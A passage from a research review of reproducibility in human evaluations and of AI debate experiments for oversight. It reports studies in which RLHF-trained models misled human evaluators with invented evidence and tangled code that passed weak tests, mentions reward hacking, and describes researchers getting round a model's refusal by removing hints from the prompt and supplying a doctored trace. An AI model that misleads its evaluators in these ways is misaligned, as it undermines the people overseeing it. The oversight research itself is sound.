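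### What carries over to oversight experiments

The 5% figure is too pessimistic for the best-known oversight experiments. Khan and colleagues released their human judgments and the software for showing debates to judges, and Recchia and colleagues printed their instructions and listed their departures from the plan. Few of the NLP papers offered anything similar. Oversight experiments are also easier to check because a judge's verdict is either right or wrong, so anyone with the decisions and the answer key can recalculate the accuracy. In 26 of ReproHum's 28 experiments, evaluators gave subjective ratings, which have no right answer.

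Cost is a bigger obstacle for oversight research. ReproHum excluded any study that it estimated had paid its evaluators more than $2,000. The first experiment by Recchia and colleagues paid its 192 participants nearly £3,500 in total, so ReproHum would have excluded it however good its records were. Expensive studies are less likely to be repeated, which makes their released data more valuable.

The causes of missing information apply at least as strongly to oversight studies. Students also run many oversight experiments, and companies that test their own models have business reasons to keep details private. If a team loses the logs of live conversations with a model that the developer has since withdrawn, contacting the team will not recover them.

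ReproHum discovered most of the gaps and errors only when someone tried to set up the experiment again. An oversight team can do the same check before publication by asking a colleague from outside the project to run one session and recalculate the main result using only the team's files. If the colleague has to ask a question, a second team would probably have to ask it too, by email and years later. If reply rates are similar to those in NLP, that team would have a 39% chance of getting an answer.

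## What happened when human evaluations were repeated

From 2023 to 2025, laboratories reran the human evaluations that ReproHum had managed to document. They reported the results at ReproNLP, a yearly shared task in which several research teams work on a common problem. In each rerun, new evaluators scored the outputs of the same language systems, usually for a single quality such as fluency. Some reruns reproduced the published results almost exactly, while others failed to reproduce them. Several times, two laboratories reran the same experiment and reached opposite conclusions.

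### CV*, correlations and rankings

The organisers compared old and new results in three main ways, using the framework from Belz's *QRA++* (2025). CV* measures how far apart the repeated scores for one system are. A correlation shows whether the systems that scored high the first time also scored high the second time. The simplest measure is the share of rankings kept, which is the proportion of system pairs where the same system came out ahead both times. Belz and Thomson think rankings matter most in many contexts, because readers usually want to know which system is better.

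Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, took CV* from metrology, the science of measurement, so that researchers could compare studies that use different units. One example there is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings ranged from 87.2 to 92 grams, apparently in large part because conservators had cleaned it in between, and gave a CV* of 2.61. The formula is

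CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* / mean

where n is the number of scores and s* is their standard deviation, corrected because small samples tend to understate the spread.

Bingsheng Yao and colleagues built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five evaluators rated the readability of its output at 4.71 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Braun repeated the evaluation in *ReproHum #0031-01* (2025), five new evaluators gave an average rating of 3.85.

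1. Subtract 1 from each score so that the scale starts at zero. This gives 3.71 and 2.85, with a mean of 3.28.
2. The ordinary standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, here 0.86/1.414 = 0.608. The correction for two scores divides this by 0.798, giving s* = 0.762.
3. CV* = 100 × 1.125 × 0.762/3.28 = 26.14.

The first step matters because otherwise the same opinions would give a different CV* on a scale from 0 to 4. Without this step, the result here would be 20.03. With only two scores, the corrections almost cancel out, so CV* is very close to the difference between them as a percentage of their mean.

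In 2025, Belz and colleagues classed a CV* of up to about 10 as good, 10 to 30 as medium and anything higher as poor. They based these bands on the results of earlier reruns, so "good" means good compared with other human evaluations, not necessarily good enough to rely on. Braun's rerun was medium by this standard, but it produced the same rankings as the original.

| | Original | Braun's rerun | CV* |
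|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers written by people | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| Yao's system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| Comparison system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

The correlation was 0.99. Braun's evaluators were stricter about everything, which matters for judging how readable the questions are but not for choosing between the systems. Strictness seems to depend on the group, since a Bucharest team that had repeated the same evaluation a year earlier got a mean CV* of just 4.79 and ranked the systems in the same order.

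Two unrelated rankings order half of all pairs the same way on average, so a rerun that keeps 50% of the pairwise orderings agrees with the original no more than chance would. In 2024, one rerun of an evaluation of meeting summaries had a correlation of 0.01 with the original but ranked 12 of 21 pairs in the same order. Chance alone would give about 10 or 11, though Belz and Thomson found the result interesting. With three systems, as in Yao's study, a rerun with unrelated results would still produce the same order one time in six.

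### The 2025 results

Eight reruns in 2025 covered six experiments, including Yao's. The other five were evaluations of summaries by Yu Bai and colleagues and by Nianlong Gu and colleagues, of paraphrases by Tom Hosking and Mirella Lapata, of rewritten sentences by Emily Reif and colleagues, and of scientific definitions by Tal August and colleagues.

| Original study | What evaluators decided | Evaluators per rerun | Mean CV* | Rankings kept |
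|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai | Which of four summaries was most informative, and which least | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Hosking and Lapata | Which of two paraphrases was closer in meaning | 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both reruns |
| Yao | How readable a question and answer were (1–5) | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif | How much meaning a rewritten sentence kept (0–100) | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Gu | Which of two summaries was better overall | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 in one rerun, 0 of 1 in the other |
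| August | Whether a definition contained an error | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

Bai's result had the lowest CV* of any human evaluation in the series. Both this experiment and Hosking and Lapata's had evaluators choose between outputs, so a strict group could not give every system a low score. Hosking and Lapata's systems also scored far apart, with the best at 58 and the next best at −6 on a scale from −100 to 100. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, and a second laboratory, in Heidelberg, both reported strong agreement with the original.

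In Reif's experiment, the system that scored highest in the original (90) scored lowest in the rerun (46). That reversal accounts for five of the nine lost rankings. The other four were between systems less than 1.5 points apart in the original, so their original order meant little. The share of rankings kept counts a near-tie the same as a wide gap, so "6 of 15" makes the rerun look like a more general failure than it was.

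August's experiment did fail more generally. Its evaluators could look things up online, and the researchers counted errors under two rules.

| System | Both saw an error: original | Both: rerun | At least one saw an error: original | At least one: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

Under the stricter rule, the system with the fewest errors in the original had the most in the rerun. Under the looser rule, all three systems tied. Exactly one evaluator saw an error in about 20% of definitions in the original and 24% in the rerun, calculated as the difference between the two rules' percentages. Each pair therefore agreed at least three-quarters of the time. Such agreement, which papers often report as a sign of quality, can't show whether a different pair would apply the same standard.

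Two laboratories reran Gu's experiment. The one in Dublin agreed with the original about which system was better and the one in Bielefeld did not, even though Bielefeld's scores were closer to the original's (a CV* of 23, against 43 for Dublin). In Bielefeld, the systems' average ranks were 1.46 and 1.49, so close that a few changed verdicts would have reversed their order. Neither result is strong evidence about whether the original ranking was right.

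### The same measures on an oversight result

Most oversight experiments compare only two procedures, so a rerun whose results were unrelated to the original's would still rank them in the same order half the time. CV* can also mislead, as the lighthouse study and its hypothetical rerun show.

| What the team compares | Original | Rerun | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in consultancies | 70% | 71% | 1.4 |
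| Accuracy in debates | 80% | 75% | 6.4 |
| Error rate in debates | 20% | 25% | 22.2 |
| Debate's lead, in points | 10 | 4 | 85.5 |

A team could truthfully describe the agreement as good, medium or poor, depending on which figure it reported. Accuracy and error rate contain the same information, but CV* divides the spread by the mean, so whichever is smaller gets a higher CV* and looks less stable. The lead, which the study set out to measure, has the highest CV*.

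None of these figures accounts for chance. The two leads differ by 6 points, and the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 8 points even if every verdict is independent, so the rerun is compatible with both the original lead and a much smaller one. Two scores are also too few to estimate a spread. In an evaluation of football reports that Belz analysed in 2021, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of two clarity scores ran from −2.75 to 3.92, although a standard deviation can't be negative. For oversight experiments, the difference between the two leads, reported with its confidence interval, is more informative than CV*.

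In *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz and Thomson (2023) reported an evaluation of customer-service summaries in which four systems' overall scores on one type of summary had CV* values between 2 and 7, but the correlation between the original and one of the reruns was only 0.11. This is close to what Belz and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had never seen, as one would expect, which is a study with an excellent average CV* but terrible correlations and rankings. Low CV* values can easily accompany a weak correlation when systems score about the same, as debate and consultancy often might. If one study found 75% for debate and 72% for consultancy, and the next found 73% and 74%, both CV* values would be below 3 even though the winner had changed.

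### What goes with good agreement

The organisers' 2025 report lists 26 measures from three years of reruns, with the design of each experiment. The organisers saw better agreement when there were more evaluators, when there were few response options, when evaluators compared outputs instead of rating each separately, and when the task was simple. Sorting the 26 measures by the first three features gives the following medians.

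| Feature | Number of measures | Median CV* |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more evaluators | 14 | 13.2 |
| Fewer than seven | 12 | 27.5 |
| Up to three response options | 17 | 15.7 |
| More than three, or a count | 9 | 26.9 |
| Relative ratings | 11 | 20.5 |
| Absolute ratings | 10 | 18.2 |

(The last two rows leave out five measures that asked evaluators to count or label things. Where a report does not give the original number of evaluators, the grouping uses the number in the reruns.)

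The **number of evaluators** is the factor with the best support. Of the 14 measures with at least seven evaluators, 13 had a CV* below 23. This pattern would be expected, because averaging over more people reduces the influence of one unusually strict or careless person. In *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser repeated a comparison of how fluently several systems wrote. Their participants called two texts equally fluent only about 20% of the time, compared with 33% to 40% in the original. After further tests with other participants, repeated ratings and a new definition of fluency, they concluded that the original had collected too few ratings and that the task may have been ambiguous. More evaluators would fix the shortage of ratings but not the ambiguity.

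Seven of the nine measures with a CV* under 11 had three response options or fewer, compared with ten of the other 17. With so few measures, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Belz and colleagues reported an average CV* of 16.35 for relative ratings and 23.06 for absolute ones. The median was slightly lower for absolute ratings, because two very poor results raised their average. Nine of the 11 relative measures had at least seven evaluators, compared with two of the ten absolute ones. Among measures with fewer than seven evaluators, relative ratings were no more reproducible. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the rating method from that of the number of evaluators.

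The two worst results came from simple counting tasks. In one experiment, the paper's two authors had counted 121 redundancies in the outputs of six systems, while outsiders counted 283 (a mean CV* of 150). For four of the systems, the authors had found one redundancy or none, which pushed CV* to or near its maximum of 199.4. The other experiment involved counting facts in basketball reports. Counting those that the game's statistics contradicted gave a CV* of 85, but counting those that the statistics supported gave a CV* of 12. This may be because contradictions were rarer, so small differences had a larger effect on CV*. Difficulty is also partly a matter of opinion, and someone who already knows which evaluations failed may readily see them as complex.

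All of these are associations in a small, non-random sample. The 26 measures come from 18 papers, and measures from the same paper often share evaluators and a design, so they carry less information than 26 separate experiments would. Five came from one paper on basketball reports, and another paper supplied three of the four best results among the small groups. The organisers also warn that a CV* from two scores isn't directly comparable with one from three, and eight of the 26 measures had only one rerun, so only two scores.

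When a Zurich laboratory repeated a test of synthetic speech, its results matched the original much better if it assumed that someone had swapped the labels of two speech systems. The organisers' list gives a mean CV* of 14.55 over both reruns, which depends on that guess. With the labels as published, the mean is 41. The guess may be right, but it was made after the results were known, and it improves the apparent agreement.

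Answering such questions would require a controlled comparison like the one Belz and colleagues planned but abandoned. Until someone runs one, using more judges is a sensible precaution, while the benefits of relative ratings and fewer options are reasonable guesses.

The organisers called the 2025 edition "likely the last", and no 2026 edition appears to have followed. In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues supported the point about numbers, advising creators of evaluation datasets to consider having more people rate each item. Thomson and colleagues argue that systematic reviews could reduce the influence of unusual samples and poor experimental practice, but the field has almost none.

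### Why judging facts is a warning for oversight

August's evaluators, much like the judges in an oversight experiment, read a confident text on a technical subject and decided whether it was true. Their experiment had the worst CV* of the six in 2025, and other factual tasks also reproduced poorly. Two laboratories repeated an evaluation of how well explanations of fact-checks covered the important points. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) supported the original findings, but the second laboratory ranked the original's best source of explanations last. Both teams recalculated the original scores from the raw responses, and their results matched neither the published figures nor each other.

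An answer key partly protects oversight experiments from differences in how strict evaluators are. In August's experiment, evaluators who marked errors readily raised every system's error rate. But in an oversight experiment where half the claims are false, stricter judges can be just as accurate overall, as the warned judges were in the earlier example. This protection is weaker when the claims are contested, because the answer key then also depends on someone's judgment.

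An oversight study on contested facts should therefore not rely on two or three judges, even if they agree with each other. As a cheap precaution, the team can give the same 30 transcripts to two separate groups of judges before the main study. If the groups' judgments differ widely, the team can clarify what counts as a false claim, or recruit more people, before spending most of its budget.

One failed rerun is also weak evidence against an original result. In at least four ReproNLP experiments, one laboratory's results supported the original finding and another's contradicted it, although both followed the same instructions. If only one laboratory had repeated each experiment, the conclusion would have depended on which one it was.

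### Language models as tie-breakers

In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) took three experiments that one rerun had supported and another had contradicted, and used language models to check which rerun was right. They gave 12 groups of three or four models nearly the same instructions as the human evaluators, then combined the models' scores in the same way as the human scores.

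| What evaluators judged | Systems | Original and supporting rerun | Original and contradicting rerun | Original and model groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of fact-check explanations | 3 | 1.00 | −0.54 | 0.84 to 0.99 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Coherence of basketball reports | 5 | 0.93 | −0.57 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Conciseness of basketball reports | 5 | 0.87 | −0.62 | 0.98 to 0.99 |
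| Grammar of basketball reports | 5 | 0.91 | −0.42 | 0.70 to 0.83 |

(The last three columns show correlations.)

The models' results agreed with the original and the supporting rerun every time. Huidrom and Belz suggest that the laboratories whose reruns contradicted the original may have had unusual evaluators or made mistakes processing the data. A correlation near zero could mean that software had lost track of which scores belonged to which texts, and a strongly negative one could mean that it had reversed the signs.

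The models' agreement is less impressive than the table suggests. The nine groups that judged the meeting summaries were different combinations of the same six models, so their judgments aren't independent. With only three systems to compare, unrelated scores would produce a correlation above 0.84 nearly one time in five. The high correlations for meeting summaries also depend heavily on the summaries written by people, which the original evaluators and all the model groups scored far above the rest. Without those summaries, the correlations between the original scores and the model groups fall to between 0.2 and 0.6. All nine groups still picked the same best system as the original evaluators, and the supporting human rerun still had a correlation of 0.88. The models mainly confirmed the undisputed finding that people wrote better summaries than the software did.

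A more basic objection is that the models may share the bias of one group of evaluators. They are trained on similar collections of human writing, and many also on human ratings. If this training has given them a preference for polished, detailed text, and the original evaluators shared it, the models' ratings will match the original results even if most readers would disagree. Adding more models doesn't solve this if they all have the same bias. Huidrom and Belz argue that training on so much text may bring models closer to the view of the whole population, but nobody has tested this for the disputed experiments. In *Ask Me Like I'm Human* (2025), the same researchers point out that agreement between models and people varies with the task and the prompt, and is currently hard to predict without human evaluations.

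The 2025 organisers used such checks on three of their own results. The models' ranking of all three systems matched August's original. For Reif's experiment, the models matched 10 of 15 rankings in the original and 9 of 15 in the rerun, so they did not clearly support either. For Gu's, they matched the original and the Dublin laboratory's result, but the average ranks were 1.33 and 1.35, an even smaller gap than the one in Bielefeld.

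Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues warn in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that checks done by models may also be hard to repeat if the models are proprietary. Huidrom and Belz avoided this problem by using models that anyone can download.

Oversight research has direct evidence that models are poor substitutes for human judges. Khan and colleagues found that debate's lead was more than twice as large with model judges as with human judges. If two human reruns found leads of 2 and 18 points, a check using model judges would probably support the larger one, even if the smaller one were right about people.

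Models are more useful for finding mistakes. If their verdicts on the same transcripts are almost the reverse of one laboratory's, that laboratory should check whether its software swapped the answer labels. If the two laboratories still disagree after checking each other's data and code, the best way to settle the disagreement is a third rerun with more judges than either of the first two.

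## Why debate experiments reached different results

Six experiments from 2022 to 2026 tested whether debate helps human judges, and they reached different conclusions. None directly replicated another. Each team changed several conditions at once, so no single change can explain the disagreement. ReproHum's laboratories, by contrast, tried to rerun the same evaluation.

The first two experiments found no benefit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used story questions from QuALITY, as Michael's and Khan's teams did later. Paid writers argued for the right and wrong answers, and 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story before deciding. The workers did best when they saw only the quotations the writers had picked out. Adding the writers' arguments did not help, and nearly a quarter of the workers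 who answered a survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a rebuttal for each side and gave judges five minutes. Again the arguments had no significant effect.

The next four experiments all reported a benefit.

| Study | Who argued | Judges' access to the source text | Turns per side | Judges | Accuracy after debate | Baseline |
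|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Paid writers | 90 seconds | 1 | Online workers, with feedback | 72% | Quotations without arguments, 73% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Paid writers | 5 minutes | 2 | Best 16 of 32 freelancers | 78% | Quotations without arguments, 81% |
| Michael and colleagues | Students and researchers | Quotations only | Up to the judge | Mostly experienced debaters, with feedback | 84% | Consultancy, 74% |
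| The same study | GPT-4 | Quotations only | Up to the judge | The same pool | 78% | Consultancy, 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 3 | 21 trained annotators, no feedback | 88% | Consultancy, 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | GPT-4o | No hidden story; debaters cited sources | 3 | 68 people with firm views on COVID-19 | 70% | Consultancy, 60% |
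| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Claude Opus 4.5 | No hidden text | 3 | Non-experts, one session each | 58% | Own answers beforehand, 41%; consultancy, 49% |

(The one-turn figures cover about half the questions, those whose wrong answer was tempting by both of the team's measures. The two-turn figures leave out abstentions and come from the rounds with the weaker incentive to abstain.)

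### Arguments compared with quotations

The early experiments tested whether arguments add anything to quotations from both sides, while Michael's and Khan's teams tested whether two debaters are better than one adviser. Both results could be right, because debate could be better than a single adviser but no better than the quotations alone.

A side experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests this may be so. It used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and limited debaters to quotations, arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, because arguments helped the debater defending the wrong answer. The team kept both in its main experiment because that seemed more natural for people to read. If it had used the same baseline as Parrish's team, it might have reported that arguments reduce accuracy. The team did not run this test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered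 a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

Michael and colleagues suggested other reasons why their result differed from the earlier ones. Their debates could continue until the judge was satisfied, judges could ask questions, and judges could not open the story. Later evidence weakens the first two explanations. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that a model judge was equally accurate after one turn and after two, and Khan's team found the same accuracy in debates with and without judges' questions. The third explanation remains plausible, since a reader may learn more from skimming a story than from two partisan paragraphs about it. But none of the six experiments changed only whether judges could open the story.

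The two-turn experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. It had 16 judges, and its reported statistics imply that only 13 were in the main analysis.

Debate looks better when it is compared with a single consultant instead of two. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the model judge was right on 57% of hard questions after hearing one consultant and 66% after a debate. When it heard two consultants who argued for opposite answers but never replied to each other, it was right on 62%. More than half of debate's lead over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, and the rest came from the debaters' replies to each other. On easier questions, the judge was about as accurate with two consultants (82.2%) as with a debate (82.5%).

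### Human and model debaters

Michael and colleagues found that debate had a ten-point lead over consultancy when people argued, but no lead when GPT-4 did. They thought GPT-4 was too bad at deceiving judges for consultancy to be a hard test. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 fooled them 13% of the time. GPT-4 also wasted space in debates by repeating quotations. Repeats made up 35% of the text it quoted, compared with 3% for people.

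This explanation is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The lead with human debaters was barely significant (p = 0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 21 points. Comparing the two leads directly, 10 points and −2, gives a p-value of about 0.15 even if every session is independent. The team also began debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July, and some participants had changed by then. The main result remained just significant (p = 0.049) after allowing for differences between judges.

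Khan and colleagues then found a clear benefit with model debaters. They used a newer model, generated 16 versions of each speech and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Better arguments are probably not the whole explanation for the change. Debate already beat consultancy in the first of the study's seven practice batches, which used gpt-4-32k, the version of GPT-4 that Michael's team had used, without selecting the best speeches. The two studies also differed in their prompts, judges and debate rules, and any of these could be responsible.

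Those practice batches are also the closest thing to a replication in this literature. Each used new questions, and the team changed the prompts, models and word limits over time. Judges were right in 86% to 92% of the debates without judges' questions, and debate beat consultancy every time the team ran both. So the result doesn't seem to depend on one prompt or one set of stories. But the same researchers ran every batch with the same pool of annotators, so the batches can't show whether another team would get the same result.

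### Judges who already have an opinion

In the experiments with hidden stories, judges had no prior opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* instead recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate led consultancy by 15 points among the mainstream judges and by 5 among the sceptics, and only the first lead was significant. This does not establish that debate works better for people with mainstream views, because a direct test of the difference between the two leads gives a p-value of about 0.10, even before accounting for each judge having decided several cases.

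*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used scientific topics on which most people have weaker opinions, such as whether researchers have made mirror-image versions of biological molecules. It reports 507 participants across five experiments, though the groups in its results tables add up to 493. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%.

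These are changes within each group. The methods section lists tests for comparing procedures, but for human judges the paper reports only one direct comparison, between two kinds of debate. Readers can make the missing comparison from the published figures, but the answer depends on the method.

- Comparing final accuracy (58% against 49%) gives a p-value of about 0.24.
- Comparing the average change (up 16 points against down 2.5) gives about 0.03, before any correction for the paper's other tests.

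The two tests gave different results because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Preregistering one of them as the main test would have determined which result counted.

Even a clear difference between the debate and consultancy groups would be hard to attribute to debate, because the groups differed in other ways. The debate group earned an average of £16.93 an hour and the consultancy group £11.48. People in the consultancy group questioned their adviser, while those in the debate group read a finished transcript.

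Other results in the paper give some support to the rise in accuracy after debate. Two further groups read a debate in the same way before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. The average gain across all three groups (324 people) was about 10 points. The 16-point gain reported in the abstract is the largest of the three.

Both papers also give enough detail to work out who changed their minds.

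| | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims: started right and stayed right | 240 of 283 (85%) | 190 of 275 (69%) |
| COVID-19 claims: started wrong and became right | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Scientific topics: started right and stayed right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Scientific topics: started wrong and became right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

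In both studies, debate's advantage over consultancy came from people who already had the right answer and kept it. People who started with the wrong answer were no more likely to correct themselves after a debate than after a consultancy. This pattern comes from exploratory analysis, but it appeared with different topics, models and judges, which makes it more convincing than either study's main result alone.

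Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on consultants being wrong half the time. In the COVID-19 study, judges were right in 84% of the consultancies where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If judges responded the same way to a more accurate consultant, consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, judges would score about 79%, compared with 70% after debate. These experiments are therefore evidence that debate protects people from an adviser that is often wrong, but not that it would improve on a mostly reliable one.

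### Model judges as substitutes

Experiments with model judges are cheaper and far more common than those with human judges, but they can't establish how debate affects people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. Both models' initial accuracy was high, probably because they already knew many of the facts.

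To make the models more like the human judges, the researchers told some of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Among people who held the false belief, scores rose from 20% to 44% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. A team that had used only Claude in place of people would have concluded that debate makes mistaken judges worse. In the COVID-19 study, results from models with invented personalities were misleading in the other direction, with the models scoring 78.5% after debates and people scoring 70.1%.

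Other work with model judges mainly helps explain when debate might work. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat a model judge answering alone when there was no hidden text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites two more recent results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A 2026 study led by Kenton found that training models through debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted. That matters to developers who plan to use model judges in training, but it is not evidence about human judgment.

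Model judges are still useful for choosing which experiments to run with people. Khan's side experiment on quotations, for example, gives a good reason to try the same comparison with human judges.

### A project that stopped after two pilots

Published results may also be misleading because teams abandon experiments that don't work. In one such case that is public, researchers at New York University tried in 2024 to test debate with a real gap in expertise instead of a hidden story. They showed non-programmers a short piece of code and two possible outputs, and asked which one the code would produce. These judges could search the web and talk to either two debaters or one consultant.

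The team ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo argued for wrong answers too poorly to fool judges reliably. The second used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading the judge. The team removed those hints and gave the model defending the wrong answer a doctored step-by-step record of the code running. That model still made obvious mistakes, and on the harder questions the model defending the right answer did too. The team dropped the project in that form and wrote up what had happened.

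The researchers did not regard this as a failure of debate. They wanted to know whether debate protects people from an AI system that can fool them, and people did too well with a single consultant for the setting to test this. Their reasoning is sound, but if teams usually abandon settings where consultancy works well, the published experiments will mostly come from settings where it works badly, and debate's advantage will seem larger and more reliable than it is. Michael's team published its GPT-4 sessions, which had 80% accuracy in consultancies, but this kind of selection would leave out similar results.

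Ten consultancies are also too few to justify such a decision. If judges were right in nine of them, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. A team could preregister a rule, such as running the main study only if consultants arguing for the wrong answer fool judges in at least 30% of 60 pilot sessions, and publish the pilots either way. Nobody knows how many other debate projects ended like this one, because most abandoned projects leave no public record.

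### A replication that could settle the disagreement

The version of Khan's experiment in which judges read finished transcripts is the best one to repeat. Its result was clear, and a second team could give the released transcripts to new judges even though GPT-4 Turbo is no longer available.

The replication should have judges read some of the original debates, some of the original consultancies, and some debates cut down to their verified quotations. The third condition is the baseline that Parrish's team used, without access to the story. Each judge would decide 15 cases of each kind in random order, covering about 45 of the 47 original stories. Training and screening would follow the original, and judges would again get no feedback.

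The team would need about 90 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point lead over consultancy, which is half the original lead. This estimate assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and a benefit that varies between judges with a standard deviation of ten points, and it applies only to conclusions about these stories. At ten minutes a case and the original rate of $35 an hour, the judges would cost about $24,000.

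Both research groups should agree on the interpretation before anyone sees the results.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Debate beats consultancy and quotations alone | Khan's finding holds, and the chance to read the story probably explains why Parrish's team found no benefit |
| Debate beats consultancy but not quotations alone | Both findings hold, because they answered different questions |
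| Debate does not beat consultancy | Khan's finding was due to chance or depended on the original judges |

A second laboratory should run the same plan at the same time. If both laboratories find that debate beats quotations alone, a follow-up could test the proposed explanation directly by giving half of a new group of judges 90 seconds with each story.

This replication would not show whether debate helps when there is no hidden text. To test that, a team could repeat the experiment on scientific topics with random assignment to debate or consultancy, equal pay, finished transcripts in both groups and a preregistered comparison between them. If the true difference in final accuracy is nine points, the team would need about 480 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 92 and 80 in the original.

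## A dispute over whether training taught models to mislead people

Researchers study debate partly because they fear that ordinary training rewards answers that merely sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that this had happened under a standard training method. After training, the models were right no more often, but people approved many more of their wrong answers. Another team then ran the released code and found faults in how Wen's team had trained its models. The dispute is about that training rather than the human judgments.

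### What Wen's team measured

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), asking people to rate every answer would cost too much. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict people's ratings, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, a small model called Llama 2 had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage from QuALITY and argue for its choice. In the second, another small model had to write programs to solve problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises.

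For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments collected in Khan's debate study and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. The team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because people in a pilot had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

The team then tested whether people could tell right outputs from wrong ones. It hired 45 readers through Upwork and kept 35 after a training phase, removing those who were often wrong or who agreed with everything. It also kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. For each task, the evaluators judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, from before and after feedback training, without knowing which version had produced them. No one saw the same question twice.

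Readers had three minutes with the passage, the question and the model's argument. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, which came to $30 to $60 an hour if they used all three minutes. Programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned from $1 per verdict up to $9 for a correct one given with full confidence. This scheme discouraged people from admitting doubt, so the team warned against treating their confidence ratings as true probabilities.

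| Task and source of the reward | Approval of all outputs | Wrong verdicts | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, debate-study judgments | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

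(The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

The paper's abstract says false approvals increased by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, meaning percentage points in both cases. The reading figure comes from the first row, where people ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

The human evidence is fairly strong for reading. The team compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models, to account for some people being more careful than others, and the increase was significant in both reading settings (p = 0.003). For programming, the increase was barely significant (p = 0.049) because there were only ten evaluators, although the error rate rose for nine of them.

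Evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. The trained programming model wrote code too tangled to follow easily, so evaluators relied on the few tests they wrote themselves, which the code often passed. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

### What the released code contained

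*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as a plan to extend the work using feedback from AI instead of people. The researchers first reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They reproduced the part of the result that needs no human participants: the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly.

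But each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen's team had released answered B 88.5% of the time. Wen's team had not known about this pattern, which prompted Chandna and colleagues to read the code closely.

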